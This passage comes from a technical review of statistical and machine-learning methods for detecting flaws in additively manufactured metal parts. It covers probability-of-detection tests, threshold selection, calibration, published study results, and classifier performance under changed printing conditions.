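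The opposite problem is a floor, where the classifier appears to find tiny flaws because false alarms land on them. The random matches described earlier, which hit 18% of flaws at a matching distance of 250 µm, would create a floor. A floor flattens the fitted curve and can make a90 far too large. The handbook describes inspectors with a calculated a90 of over an inch (25 mm) who had found all 12 flaws larger than about 0.15 inches (4 mm).

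The results also depend somewhat on whether the model uses size or its logarithm. For one of the handbook's data sets, a90/95 was 0.197 inches with plain size and 0.211 with the logarithm. Analysts should choose the version that fits the data best, and the handbook warns them not to choose one because it gives the smallest a90/95.

### The 29-flaw test

A simpler test uses flaws of a single size. ASTM's *Quantifying Probability of Detection (POD) Using the Binomial Distribution* calls it the point estimate method. The inspector gets 29 independent chances to find a flaw of the target size and passes by finding all 29. If the true detection rate were only 90%, the chance of doing so would be:

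0.9²⁹ = 0.047

A classifier that detects 90% of flaws has a 4.7% chance of detecting all 29 flaws in a test. Because that chance is below 5%, a perfect score supports a claim of at least 90% detection with 95% confidence. With 28 flaws the chance would be 5.2%, just above the limit.

One miss is acceptable if the plan calls for 46 flaws. A classifier that detects 90% of flaws has a 4.8% chance of missing at most one (0.9⁴⁶ + 46 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴⁵). The tester has to choose the plan beforehand. A tester who accepts 29 detections out of 29, but adds 17 more flaws after a single miss and accepts if all 17 are detected, would pass the same classifier 7.2% of the time.

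Good classifiers often fail these tests.

| True detection rate | Chance of passing with 29 of 29 | Chance of passing with at most 1 miss in 46 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4.7% | 4.8% |
| 95% | 23% | 32% |
| 98% | 56% | 77% |
| 99% | 75% | 92% |

A classifier that finds 95% of flaws at the target size would fail the 29-flaw test about three times out of four. Developers should aim for a detection rate of about 99% at that size before attempting the test.

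Showing 99% detection with the same confidence takes 299 flaws without a miss, and showing 99.9% takes 2,995. Few manufacturers could afford to make that many flaws and confirm each one by sectioning. They also can't use a fitted curve to find the flaw size that is detected 99.9% of the time. In the worked example, the formula puts that size at about 1,700 µm, more than twice that of the largest flaw in the test.

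NASA has long used this approach to qualify inspections, and *Optimizing Probability of Detection Point Estimate Demonstration* describes how to plan such tests. NASA's *Nondestructive Evaluation Requirements for Fracture-Critical Metallic Components* (2023) covers hardware whose fracture control depends on a measured probability of detection. NASA also has guidance for tests with fewer than 29 flaws. According to AFGROW, the US Air Force prefers to fit the whole detection curve because it is more useful. Calculating a part's risk requires the detection rate at every flaw size, which the 29-flaw test does not provide.

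A single-size test also assumes that the inspection finds larger flaws at least as easily. That is usually reasonable for ultrasound or CT, but a network trained mostly on small pores might not recognise a large, sprawling void. A classifier test should therefore include some larger flaws.

The same arithmetic works for false alarms. Koshti (2019), of NASA's Johnson Space Center, uses the binomial method to estimate the false-alarm rate from the number of false reports. According to the handbook, a test with no false alarms at 150 sound locations shows with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 2%. Showing that a system raises no more than one false alarm per ten parts would take about 30 parts' worth of sound metal with no false alarms.

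### From detection rate to escapes

The number of defective parts that reach customers depends on how many defective parts are printed as well as on the classifier's detection rate. If a factory prints 1,000 parts, of which 10 are defective, a classifier that catches 90% of defective parts and rejects 5% of good ones will, on average, pass one defective part and reject about 50 good ones.

| | Defective | Good | Total |
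|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 9 | 49.5 | 58.5 |
| Accepted | 1 | 940.5 | 941.5 |

On average, the factory accepts about 942 parts, one of them defective, and rejects about 50 good parts to catch 9 bad ones. The chance of catching all 10 bad parts is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%.

Inspection lowers the share of defective parts from 1% to about 0.1%. If the printing process improved so that only one part in 1,000 was defective, the same classifier would let through about one defective part in 10,000. To reach that level through better detection alone, the classifier would have to catch about 99% of defective parts, and demonstrating that detection rate would take the 299-flaw test. Improving the process may well be cheaper.

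The 90% detection rate in this calculation must apply to the defective parts the factory makes. If the test flaws were mostly 700 µm across and the real ones are mostly 400 µm, the classifier will catch fewer than 90%, and the escape calculation should weight the detection curve by how often each flaw size occurs in production.

### Two inspections

Two miss rates multiply only when the misses are unrelated, as in the earlier example with 300 µm flaws. If a CT scan also caught 90% of defective parts and its misses were unrelated to the classifier's, on average only 0.1 of the 10 defective parts would escape both checks.

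Now suppose that nine of the ten parts have a large flaw that each inspection finds 99% of the time, and the tenth has a small, thin flaw that each finds 9% of the time. Each inspection still finds 90% of the flaws on average. The chance that both miss the thin flaw is 0.91 × 0.91 = 83%. The nine large flaws add almost nothing to the expected number of escapes, which is about 0.83 rather than 0.1. If the false alarms are unrelated, the second inspection nearly doubles the number of good parts rejected, from about 50 to 97.

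In general, the share that both miss is the product of the two miss rates plus their covariance, a measure of how far they rise and fall together:

P(both miss) = m1 · m2 + cov(m1, m2)

If small flaws are harder for both methods to detect, the covariance between the methods' miss probabilities is positive. Separate demonstration tests cannot measure this covariance, because each gives only an average miss rate. Engineers have to run both inspections on the same flaws and count the ones that both miss. To claim a combined detection rate of 99%, they again need 299 flaws, each found by at least one of the two methods.

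The same reasoning applies when a person reviews the classifier's reports, so the test has to include both the classifier and the reviewer. A reviewer who sees only the flagged regions can remove false alarms but cannot catch a flaw the classifier missed. The handbook also rules out testing only the best inspector, so the test should use several reviewers chosen at random from those who will do the job.

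### Setting and freezing the threshold

Engineers should choose the threshold from development data, before the demonstration test starts. They can calculate a90/95 and the false-alarm rate at a range of thresholds and plot the two together, as the handbook's software does for systems that report a signal. Any threshold whose a90/95 exceeds the required flaw size is too strict. Among the rest, the best choice is usually the one with the fewest false alarms that still leaves a margin for passing the test. If every threshold that meets the flaw-size requirement rejects too many good parts, the classifier is unsuitable for that job.

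Cost can also guide the choice. If the classifier outputs a true probability *p* that a region is flawed, flagging the region makes sense when the expected cost of a miss exceeds that of a false alarm. The break-even point is:

p = cost of false alarm / (cost of false alarm + cost of miss)

If a miss costs 1,000 times as much as a false alarm, the classifier should flag a part when the predicted probability of a defect exceeds about 0.1%. Much machine-learning software defaults to a threshold of 50%, which treats the two errors as equally bad. For a part whose failure could kill someone, though, the threshold must first achieve the required detection rate, and cost only helps to choose among thresholds that do.

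The threshold then stays fixed along with the rest of the classifier. The handbook calls for the test to use the same software and decision levels as production, and any later change to the process requires another demonstration.

Testing repeatedly on the same flaws is a form of the data leakage described earlier. Suppose a team tests ten versions of a classifier on the same 29 flaws, and each version has a true detection rate of only 90%. If their results were independent, the chance that at least one version found all 29 would be 38%, compared with 5% for a single version. If the results were correlated, the chance would be lower, but usually still above 5%. The handbook condemns the common practice of adjusting filters and methods on a test set and then reporting the results from that set.

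A team can validly set a threshold directly from 29 independent flaws of the target size that the network has never seen, by using the lowest score among them. By the same calculation as the 29-flaw test, the team can then be 95% confident that at least 90% of further flaws of the same kind will score at or above the threshold. The team must choose this rule in advance and measure false alarms on separate data. One faint flaw among the 29 could force the threshold so low that the classifier flags almost everything.

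### Uncertainty for a single output

Detection curves describe performance over many flaws, but someone looking at one flagged region wants to know how far to trust that result. Two families of methods are meant to estimate this.

A classifier is calibrated if its scores can be read as probabilities, so that about 80% of the regions it scores at 0.8 are flawed. Engineers check this by grouping regions with similar scores and counting how many in each group contain a flaw. If 200 regions have scores near 0.8 and only 120 of them contain a flaw, the classifier is overconfident. They can correct this by fitting a log-odds curve like the one above to data that the network did not train on, using the raw score in place of flaw size.

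The calibration guarantee is an average over all regions with the same score, in data like the calibration data. A well-calibrated classifier can still fail to find flaws. If one region in 1,000 is flawed, a program that gives every region a score of 0.1% is perfectly calibrated but cannot distinguish flawed regions from sound ones. The overall calibration error can also be low only because the thousands of sound regions have scores near zero, so the check should concentrate on scores near the threshold.

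Calibration also depends on how common flaws are. If a classifier is calibrated on a test set with equal numbers of flawed and sound regions, a score of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1 that a region is flawed. If only one region in 1,000 is flawed in production, those odds shrink by a factor of 999, and the true probability is about 0.4%.

Conformal prediction gives each region a list of labels that the software cannot rule out: "flaw", "sound" or both. The user picks an error rate, say 10%, and the method guarantees that the list includes the true label at least 90% of the time. It works with any classifier and does not assume a shape for the detection curve. It does assume that the calibration regions and the new ones are interchangeable, as if drawn at random from the same population.

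The basic version is of little use for rare flaws. If 99.9% of regions are sound, a system that always answers "sound" is right 99.9% of the time and easily meets the 90% target while missing every flaw. The remedy is to calibrate on flaws separately. With *n* calibration flaws and an allowed miss rate α, the threshold is the *k*th lowest of their scores:

k = α · (n + 1), rounded down

When the threshold is calibrated on known flaws, a new flaw scores at or above it with probability at least 1 − α. Calibrating on sound regions in the same way gives a second threshold. A region whose score fits both classes gets both labels, and inspectors can examine it by another method.

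This guarantee is weaker than 90/95. With 29 flaws and a 10% miss rate, *k* is 3, so the conformal threshold is the third-lowest score, while the 90/95 rule uses the lowest. The conformal guarantee is an average over all the sets of 29 flaws that the team might have drawn. When the team draws a single set, there is about a 43% chance that the resulting threshold detects less than 90% of future flaws, compared with 4.7% if the threshold is the lowest score.

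The conformal guarantee also averages over the flaw sizes in the calibration set. If most of those flaws are large, the method can meet its target while missing nearly all the small ones. Engineers can calibrate separately for each size range, but then they need enough flaws in every range.

Neither method reliably warns of a new kind of flaw. If production moves to a different machine or a new powder batch, the new regions no longer come from the same distribution as the calibration data, and a confident score may be wrong. Calibration flaws therefore need to come from many builds, as test flaws do.

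## What published tests show about missed flaws

Few published tests measure the detection rate for flaws of each size, which fatigue engineers need. The most complete test used a nickel alloy. There is much less evidence on Ti-6Al-4V, and many papers report high scores for tasks other than finding flaws inside the metal.

### The Oak Ridge and RTX study

Oak Ridge National Laboratory worked on this test with the aerospace company RTX, which printed the parts in Inconel 718, a nickel alloy, on an EOS M290 machine. Snow and colleagues gave all four builds the same layout of 46 small coupons for CT scanning and two large blocks that threw spatter over them. The coupons scanned from the first two builds contained few flaws. For the build that supplied most of the flaws, the team weakened the gas flow, printed the spatter blocks with settings known to cause keyholes, let the laser scan along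 the direction of the gas and made the layers 80 µm thick instead of 40 µm. CT scans of all 46 coupons from that build showed 5,915 flaws, of which 1,689 were more than 200 µm across. Most of them lay in the coupons just downstream of the spatter blocks.

The first network gave each pixel a single label. In a test on the five coupons just downstream of the blocks, it correctly labelled 39.4% of the pixels in large flaws (about 150 µm or more across). It labelled 43.7% of these pixels as sound metal and 14.8% as harmless spatter. It did far worse on smaller flaws, labelling 91.2% of their pixels as sound metal.

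The team points out that a pixel score is not the best measure of a system that only has to find flaws, since marking a third of a flaw's pixels may be enough to send an inspector to the right place. When the team scored one coupon by flaw instead of by pixel, the network found every flaw of about 375 µm or more. A fuller analysis, following the Department of Defense handbook, gave an a90/95 of about 661 µm. In that analysis, the network found almost every flaw above 400 µm and missed only one above 600 µm.

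The 375 µm and 661 µm figures use different definitions of size. The first is the diameter of a sphere with the same volume as the flaw, and the second is the diameter of a circle with the same area. A flat disc 661 µm across and 80 µm thick, for example, has the same volume as a sphere only 374 µm across. Fatigue calculations use the area facing the load, so a supplier who quotes the volume-based size of a flat void makes it look much less dangerous than it is.

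In the one miss above 600 µm, the network had detected something but labelled it harmless spatter. Many of the smaller misses had the same cause. A manufacturer could treat every spatter mark as a suspected flaw. In the pixel test, this would have raised the share of large-flaw pixels caught from 39.4% to 54.2%, but only about one in seven of the extra pixels flagged would have belonged to a large flaw.

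Snow and colleagues think the curve understates the system's performance. The network's single large mark over a cluster counted as a hit on every small flaw in it, which flattens the fitted curve and raises a90/95. But treating clustered flaws as independent can make the confidence bound too tight. The team would have to refit the curve with each cluster counted once to find out which error is larger.

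The test conditions also limit where the result applies. Most of the flaws came from one build, which used layers twice as thick as the manufacturer's default and also supplied flaws for training. Spatter caused most of that build's large flaws.

### The second network

The second network could give a pixel several labels. The team trained it on the earlier layers plus three layers from a new build, then applied it to that build. On the validation data, its accuracy for large-flaw pixels was 99.8%, but its recall was 69.9% and its precision 10.4%. It missed about three in ten large-flaw pixels, and about nine in ten of the pixels it marked as large flaws were something else.

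These figures imply that only about one pixel in 3,000 belonged to a large flaw, so a program that never reported a flaw would have been more accurate than the network, at about 99.97%. The network's area under the ROC curve was also high, at 0.99, but its area under the precision-recall curve was only 0.36.

The false-alarm rate was 0.2% of pixels. A part with a 100 × 100 mm cross-section has a million 100 µm pixels per layer, so that rate would produce about 2,000 falsely flagged pixels per layer. A persistence rule would remove many of these, but the project's final report doesn't state how many false alarms would remain per part.

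The team also counted how many individual flaws the network detected in the gauge sections of fatigue test bars, the narrow middle part where the bar should break. The network found every flaw larger than about 625 µm, but the count excluded all flaws within 1 mm of the surface.

Leaving out flaws in the outer millimetre is a serious gap for fatigue, because cracks tend to start near the surface. In a round bar 10 mm across, that millimetre makes up 36% of the cross-section. The laser also usually scans the edge of a part with different settings from the interior, so flaws near the edge may form differently and give different signals. The hit rate is therefore good evidence only for parts that have at least the outer millimetre machined off.

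### Comparison with conventional inspection

Snow and colleagues conclude that their system's detection is comparable to conventional nondestructive inspection. The project's journal article, *Scalable in situ non-destructive evaluation of additively manufactured components* (2023), makes the same claim. But the team did not have inspectors examine the same coupons with a conventional method, and the final report does not give an a90/95 for any conventional method.

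661 µm compares well with some published figures for finding hidden cracks around aircraft fasteners, but those cracks have little in common with voids inside printed parts. In a master's thesis at the Royal Military College of Canada, Uemura found an a90/95 of 2.0 mm for a pulsed eddy-current method that looks for such cracks. An older eddy-current method, which requires removing the fasteners, achieves about 1.3 mm.

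CT is a more relevant comparison, and its performance depends heavily on part size. It probably outperformed the Oak Ridge network on Baig and colleagues' 10 mm aluminium bar, where it often detected lack-of-fusion flaws larger than 95 µm. But it missed nearly all the flat seeded flaws in NASA's HR-1 cylinders.

For large parts, the network may well detect flaws better than CT. In the team's scan of a large engine component with 125 µm voxels, a void 661 µm wide and 80 µm thick would fill only part of a voxel's depth and could easily disappear in the noise. The team printed the component partly to test this idea. They cut out two sections and scanned them with 78 µm voxels, but found too few flaws to calculate a hit rate. This could mean that the metal was sound or that the scans missed flaws. At least one flaw appeared in both the sensor data and the scan, so detection is possible in such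 a part, but this result doesn't show how often it happens.

The study used CT results as the correct answers, so it could not have shown that the network detects flaws better than CT. A fair comparison would check both against sectioned metal.

None of the studies discussed here measured how many flaws human inspectors miss when they read CT scans of printed parts. Without that figure, nobody can say whether a classifier that reads CT scans would miss more or fewer flaws than the inspector it would replace.

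A manufacturer also has to determine whether the part can tolerate the flaws the system misses. Murakami's formula gave a fatigue limit of 253 MPa for Ti-6Al-4V with an internal void 661 µm across. The stress amplitude in service would have to stay below about 169 MPa with NASA's recommended factor of 1.5 on cyclic loads. This limit assumes that a detection curve measured on a nickel alloy also holds for titanium, which the Oak Ridge study did not test.

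### Evidence on Ti-6Al-4V

The closest titanium counterpart is a pilot study, *AI-based defect detection and self-healing in metal additive manufacturing* (2025). The researchers printed a specimen, raising or lowering the laser's energy density by up to 30% in some regions. They recorded the heat of each layer by optical tomography, then scanned the specimen with a very high-resolution CT system. In the dataset published under the same title, Akmal and Kuva (2025) identify the printer as an EOS M290, the model RTX used.

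Raising the energy density by 30% increased porosity from 27 to 337 parts per million. All the pores were smaller than 112 µm. A network trained on 211 examples sorted regions outside its training set into six types of defective region with 94% accuracy.

Optical tomography pixels are about 100 µm wide, so most of these pores were probably smaller than a pixel. The network more likely responded to the heat pattern of an altered energy setting than to the pores themselves. That could help detect process drift. But the 94% measures how well the network distinguished kinds of defective region and cannot be converted into the chance of missing a pore of a given size.

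The study also found that printing at the standard settings could heal defective regions up to about seven layers deep. All the gaps of that thickness remained in the HR-1 experiment, but the flaws and alloys differed, so neither result gives a general rule.

The table lists the titanium results that include an independent check on the metal.

| Study | What was tested | Machine | Flaws or regions | Reference | Result |
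|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI-based defect detection and self-healing in metal additive manufacturing* | Network reading optical tomography | EOS M290 | 211 training examples, pores under 112 µm | High-resolution CT | 94% accuracy over six classes |
| Parikh and colleagues | Limits on a layer's average brightness | Laser powder bed printer | 142 specimens | Examination of a flagged layer | Porosity confirmed in one flagged layer |
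| *Efficacy of X-ray Computed Tomography for Flaw Detection* | CT of a thin section | Not an in-process test | More than 1,000 flaws of 5 to 70 µm | Automated sectioning | 52 flaws confirmed in the CT data |

Only the last row gives a rate of missed flaws, about 95%, and that rate is for CT. Bonato and colleagues also tested classifiers on Ti-6Al-4V, but their test set was balanced and came from the same parts as the training data, so their scores don't show how many flaws a classifier would miss in a new build.

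Researchers at Penn State developed much of the approach that these studies use. In *Machine Learning for Defect Detection for PBFAM Using High Resolution Layerwise Imaging*, Petrich, Gobert and colleagues photographed every layer, took the correct labels from CT scans, and trained two kinds of classifier to separate flaws from normal metal. *Application of supervised machine learning for defect detection*, also from the Penn State group, describes how a classifier classifies each small neighbourhood in the stack of images. In *Toward in-situ flaw detection in laser powder bed fusion additive manufacturing*, Snow, Diehl and colleagues later compared two kinds of neural network on photographs taken under different lighting before and after powder spreading.

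Scoring neighbourhoods has the same weakness as scoring pixels, so a detection curve would require grouping the neighbourhoods into flaws first. Anyone citing this work as evidence on titanium should check which alloy each build used.

None of the titanium results above gives an a90/95 for an in-process classifier or shows how well one detects flaws near the surface, lack-of-fusion flaws of known size, or flaws that remain after hot isostatic pressing. More generally, *High-Fidelity Optical Monitoring of Laser Powder Bed Fusion via Aperture Division Multiplexing* (2024) notes that monitoring needs better sensitivity before it can reliably find the finest pores that affect fatigue. For now, a manufacturer that wants to accept titanium parts based on a classifier's results would have to run its own tests to measure the detection curve.

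### Photodiodes and cameras compared

In an Imperial College study, de Winton and colleagues scored several systems on the same parts. They printed 45 cylinders of 316L stainless steel, each 5 mm across and 20 mm tall, on a Renishaw AM250. They defocused the laser by different amounts to vary the porosity, then cut each cylinder halfway up and measured the porosity of the polished section.

A high-speed camera looking along the laser's path recorded the melt pool 100,000 times a second. The team added up the brightness of 2,500 camera pixels to imitate a photodiode, so both systems recorded exactly the same events. They tested the raw photodiode signal, a processed version of it, the number of spatter particles in the camera images, and a k-nearest-neighbours model that combined several camera measurements. The model predicts porosity from the most similar examples in its training data.

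The team set each system to a false-alarm rate of 10%, counting cylinders with at least 0.5% porosity as defective.

| System | Defective cylinders detected | Chance of detection at exactly 0.5% porosity | Porosity detected 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw photodiode signal | 25% | 17% | Never reached |
| Processed photodiode signal | 84% | 20% | 7% |
| Number of spatter particles | 62% | 17% | 13% |
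| Combined camera measurements | 95% | 45% | 1.7% |

The processed photodiode's results are nearly as good as the camera's in the first column, but the last column shows that it reliably detected porosity only in metal too porous to use. The camera did better, but porosity still had to be more than three times the 0.5% limit for reliable detection. De Winton and colleagues conclude that none of the four systems was ready for industrial use.

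Processing the photodiode signal made a large difference because the printer, an AM250, fires its laser in pulses. A well-focused beam makes the melt pool brighten and dim sharply with each pulse. Defocusing weakens this pattern, so the team measured how much the signal varied over 20 readings. A printer with a continuous laser would probably not show the pattern, so the method might not work there.

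A cylinder's overall porosity is also a poor measure of flaw size. A single void 300 µm across would add only 0.004% to the porosity of one of these cylinders, so a very dense cylinder could still contain a void large enough to start a fatigue crack. The test is therefore better for detecting bad settings or a failing laser than isolated flaws.

In his later thesis, *Defect detection in laser powder bed fusion using coaxial melt pool monitoring*, de Winton (2023) used much smaller volumes. His system had an 80% probability of detecting porosity above 0.2% in 2 mm cubes, with a false-alarm rate of 10%. In a cube that size, 0.2% porosity could be one void about 310 µm across or nearly 4,000 pores of 20 µm, and the single void would matter far more for fatigue. The false-alarm rate is also a problem, because a part with 100 cubic centimetres of metal contains 12,500 such cubes and would produce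 about 1,250 false alarms.

Photodiodes also give an imperfect guide to spatter. Wilkinson, Rendell and Barba (2025), in *A spatial statistics framework for detection of build defects*, printed six cubes of the aluminium alloy AlSi10Mg beside a block that threw spatter. They divided the cubes into 200 µm voxels and compared the photodiode signal with porosity from CT. The average signal correlated with porosity at up to −0.6, and a combination of several statistics reached 0.68. If the relationship is linear, a correlation of 0.68 accounts for less than half the variation in porosity. That may be enough to direct inspectors to suspect areas, but the method would miss many of the flaws if it were used alone.

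### Fewer false alarms from combined sensors

Combining sensors can cut false alarms sharply, at least for faults that affect a large area. In *Multi Phenomena Melt Pool Sensor Data Fusion for Enhanced Process Monitoring*, Gaikwad, Williams and colleagues printed 27 cylinders of 316L on the same model of printer, again changing the laser's focus to imitate a dirty optical window. They measured the melt pool's shape, brightness and temperature, and the spatter around it. They then used a support vector machine, a fairly simple classifier that draws boundaries between groups of data, to identify which of nine focus settings had produced each example.

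At a detection rate of about 90%, the classifier's false-alarm rate was about 10% with either the melt-pool images or the temperature data alone, and about 0.1% with both. Using both also reduced the share of missed cases at the classifier's own decision settings.

| Input to the support vector machine | False alarms | Missed cases |
|---|---|---|
| Melt-pool shape and spatter | 2% | 16% |
| Melt-pool temperature | 4% | 32% |
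| Both | 0.5% | 4% |

The improvement was smaller when the team used the classifier to identify the type of porosity in each cylinder. It missed 5% of cases with both inputs, compared with 12% with shape and spatter alone and 24% with temperature alone. On the focus task, combining the data did not help a deep network that used the raw images. The network missed 3% of cases with the high-speed images alone and 5% with both kinds of data, and its false-alarm rate was 0.2% either way. Extra sensors may therefore help a simple model far more than a complex one.

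A false-alarm rate of 0.1% would reduce the 1,250 false alarms in the 12,500-block part to about 12. However, Gaikwad and colleagues measured that rate for a laser that stayed out of focus throughout a cylinder. Every frame showed the same fault, but a spatter particle affects a tiny area for a moment. A buyer cannot assume that the same combination of sensors would reduce false alarms for single lack-of-fusion flaws until somebody tests it on such flaws.

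### Accuracy above 95%

*An Objective Means of Evaluating In-Situ Defect Detection Systems* (Edwards, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) reports that there is still no standard way to evaluate in-process monitoring and that few groups use probability-of-detection and false-alarm analysis. Many papers report accuracy instead. The Oak Ridge and RTX team found the usual machine-learning measures inadequate for judging flaw detection. Their second network, for example, was 99.8% accurate but missed 30% of flaw pixels.

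Accuracy does put a limit on the share of missed flaws, but only when flaws are common enough in the test:

highest possible miss rate = (1 − accuracy) / share of cases with a flaw

A classifier that is 99% accurate can have missed at most 10% of the flawed cases if they make up 10% of the test set, but it could have missed all of them if they make up 1%. A paper that gives accuracy without the number of flawed cases therefore leaves the miss rate unknown.

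Some high scores also come from tasks other than detecting flaws. Akmal, Macarie and colleagues (2023), in *Defect detection in laser-based powder bed fusion process*, achieved 100% accuracy on 316L stainless steel with a convolutional network and with a much simpler model, logistic regression. They printed one specimen on an EOS M290, raised or lowered the laser's energy density by 10% or 20% in some layers, and used the models to identify which of five settings had produced each optical tomography image. The labels did not record whether a layer contained a flaw. Polished sections showed pores even in the standard layers, where porosity averaged 0.096%, compared with 0.24% in the layers with 20% less energy.

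The test was also easy because the random split of 2,238 images often put almost identical neighbours of a test image in the training set. A third model made one error in 225 test images, labelling a layer with 10% extra energy as standard. The paper gives the model's accuracy as 99.6%, but only about 100 of the test images came from altered layers, so the model missed about 1% of those. Akmal and colleagues call for more samples and for destructive and nondestructive tests to check how many flaws the altered settings caused.

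*TransMatch* (Ilani and Banad, 2025) reports 98.91% accuracy for a network that recognises cracks, holes, pinholes and spatter. The images came from an electron microscope, which shows the surface of the finished metal, so the score doesn't measure how well the network finds flaws below it. The labelled examples came from only 34 images. If small crops from the same image went into both the training and test sets, which seems likely, the test was easier than examining a new part would be.

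Another paper by the same researchers, *AM-DefectNet* (2025), cites earlier accuracies of up to 98.44% for predicting porosity. Its own best model was 92.47% accurate at classifying melt pools as desirable, lack of fusion, balling (where the melt breaks up into beads) or keyhole. The data came from published experiments covering 21 alloys, including Ti-6Al-4V, and the test did not involve inspecting a part. The model's inputs included the melt pool's width and depth, and the paper describes a melt pool as in keyhole mode when its depth exceeds half its width, so the model could identify many keyhole cases by applying that rule. A monitoring system would not normally have the depth during printing, because engineers usually measure it by cutting through the metal.

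A matching pore count can be as misleading as high accuracy. *High-Precision Real-Time Pores Detection in LPBF using Thermal Energy Density (TED) Signals* (2024) estimates the number of pores in a whole part from heat signals and checks it against the number in a CT scan. Suppose the CT scan and the system both find 100 pores, but only 60 of the system's pores are in the right places. The system has then missed 40 pores and raised 40 false alarms, even though the totals match.

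A test can count missed flaws only if it matches individual flaws by position. *Estimating Pore Location of PBF-LB/M Processes with Segmentation Models* describes most earlier attempts to predict porosity as too imprecise to place a pore within a layer. The Oak Ridge study matched flaws this way, so its 661 µm figure is more useful to a fatigue engineer than any of the accuracies above.

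## Keeping a validated classifier valid after a change

A detection curve holds only for the conditions under which engineers measured it. Oak Ridge's a90/95 of 661 µm came from one model of printer and one nickel alloy, and mostly from a build with 80 µm layers. If a factory runs the same network on 40 µm layers or fits a new camera, its engineers no longer know the detection rate. Conditions can also change unintentionally, for example when dirt builds up on a window.

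### What changes in production

| Change | Effect on the signal |
|---|---|
| Different printer | The beam's width and intensity differ, and so do the camera angle and lighting |
| More lasers | Vapour from one melt pool can block another beam, and a photodiode that views the whole plate adds up the glow of several pools |
| Different alloy | The metal melts, boils and glows differently, so normal brightness shifts |
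| New or reused powder | Grain size and oxygen content alter how the powder spreads and absorbs light |
| Part shape | Overhangs and areas with short laser tracks stay hotter, so sound metal looks brighter |
| Layer thickness | Spatter changes, and images of neighbouring layers show metal at different depths |
| Gas flow | More vapour and spatter stay over the plate |
| Ageing or replaced sensor | Brightness, contrast or pixel size changes although the printing does not |

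Yang, Rao and colleagues note in *Six-sigma Quality Management of Additive Manufacturing* that even within one machine, the beam's intensity and diameter differ slightly across the build plate, so testing only on flaws in the middle doesn't cover the corners.

Upgrading a sensor can also invalidate a classifier. Snow and colleagues replaced their printer's original visible-light camera and got much sharper images with more contrast. If a new camera halves the pixel size, a spatter mark that was three pixels wide becomes six. Filters trained on the smaller mark may not respond to it, and any clean-up rule based on pixel counts will be wrong.

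Changes can also combine to cause flaws. When Snow and colleagues lowered only the gas pressure, from 0.79 to 0.63 millibar, the seven coupons they scanned still had few flaws. Flaws became common only in the build that combined the weaker gas flow with the other changes described earlier.

A slightly dirty window can make a classifier miss most of the flaws it used to catch. Suppose a photodiode reads 100 on average over sound metal, with a standard deviation of 2, and the software flags anything above 106. A flaw that raises the average to 108 exceeds the limit 84% of the time. If dirt then blocks 5% of the light, the flaw reads about 102.6 on average and exceeds the limit only 4% of the time. False alarms also almost disappear, so the operators may think the system has improved.

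### Classifiers tested under new conditions

Pandiyan, Wróbel and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable zero-shot transfer learning for cross-domain In-Situ acoustic monitoring*, measured how much a change of powder and laser power can degrade a defect classifier. They printed 316L stainless steel with a microphone in the chamber and trained models to tell from the sound whether the laser was melting too little metal (lack of fusion), melting it properly or forming keyholes. The training powder had a median grain size of 42 µm. They then tested the models, without retraining, on a 30 µm powder and with the laser power shifted by 20 W.

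| Model | Lack-of-fusion recall, original powder | Lack-of-fusion recall, finer powder |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network, 46,455 parameters | 98.3% | 57.3% |
| Smaller network, 7,951 parameters | 98.0% | 56.8% |
| Wavelet model, 7,991 parameters | 98.5% | 95.0% |

On the new powder, the standard network's miss rate for lack of fusion rose from 1.7% to 42.7%, and it labelled every missed case as properly melted metal. Its recall for keyholes hardly changed, so its average accuracy of 77.8% does not show how badly it did on lack of fusion.

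The wavelet model starts with 18 filters, each responding to a band of sound frequencies. Training adjusts the bands, and a small classifier uses the energy in each band instead of the raw waveform. The two standard networks did equally badly although one was six times larger, so the wavelet model's advantage comes from its design rather than its size. But the wavelet model's miss rate also rose, from 1.5% to 5%.

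These figures are based on sound clips, not individual flaws. Each clip lasted 12.5 milliseconds, during which the laser travelled 10 mm at the lack-of-fusion settings, so the test can't show whether the system would find a single 300 µm void. The team also split the clips at random, which may have inflated the scores on the original powder. Pandiyan and colleagues caution that the results may not carry over to other alloys or machines.

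Another experiment changed the machine, alloy, settings and camera together. Researchers trained a network on melt-pool images of nickel alloy 625 from a NIST research printer, and it was about 92% accurate on images from that printer. They then applied it to images of stainless steel 420 from a printer at National Cheng Kung University in Taiwan. Both machines printed the same part shape, and half of the 100 test images showed abnormal melt pools.

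| Training | Labelled training images from the new machine | Accuracy on the new machine |
|---|---|---|
| Old machine only | 0 | 50% |
| Adapted with 5,819 unlabelled images from the new machine | 0 | 81% |
| New network trained from scratch | 280 | 80.5% |
| Adapted network, then further training | 20 | 93.5% |

Without adaptation, the network called every image abnormal. It missed nothing, but it was useless.

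To adapt it, the researchers first shrank the old images to match the new camera's larger pixels. They then trained the network on both sets of images alongside a second network that predicted which machine each image came from. They penalised the first network whenever the second was right, which pushed it towards features common to images from both machines. Finally, they adjusted the boundary between normal and abnormal images to suit the new machine.

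The label counts in the table leave out 100 labelled images from the new machine that the researchers used to choose the network's settings. The researchers also reported only accuracy. Half the test images were abnormal, so a network with 81% accuracy could have missed up to 38% of the abnormal images, and one with 93.5% accuracy could have missed up to 13%.

Transfer learning, which reuses a trained network on a new task, reduces the number of labels needed for training but not for testing. The adapted network is a new model, so the manufacturer still needs enough confirmed flaws from the new machine to measure the network's detection curve.

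Many papers use "transfer learning" to mean something else, starting from a network trained on ordinary photographs. *Machine Learning Modeling for Real-Time Melt Pool Monitoring* did this with images from a single printer, so its high score doesn't show how well the classifier would work on a second one. Pretraining on photographs may not help much either. Sawicki and Dybała (2025), in *Enhancing Powder Bed Fusion—Laser Beam Process Monitoring*, prepared more than 260,000 samples and found that a small network could compete well with a large one that used transfer learning. Published comparisons rarely help a buyer judge any of this. For example, Ilani and Banad list earlier classifiers with accuracies from 60% to 100% but give no recall.

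Changing the alloy is a long-standing problem. Pandiyan, Drissi-Daoudi and colleagues wrote in *Deep transfer learning of additive manufacturing mechanisms across materials* (2022) that models trained to monitor one material could not be reused on another, and they tried to transfer what their networks had learned on 316L to bronze. Luo, Huang and colleagues tested transfer learning on an aluminium alloy and Ti-6Al-4V in *Harnessing of in situ processing data to predict mechanical properties*, but their network predicts mechanical properties, not flaws. Neither study shows how much flaw recall a classifier would lose if moved to Ti-6Al-4V.

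There is even less evidence on part shape. Oak Ridge's one-label network did badly on parts unlike the scanned ones, and the team found too few flaws to calculate a hit rate when it moved to a large engine component.

### Checks after release

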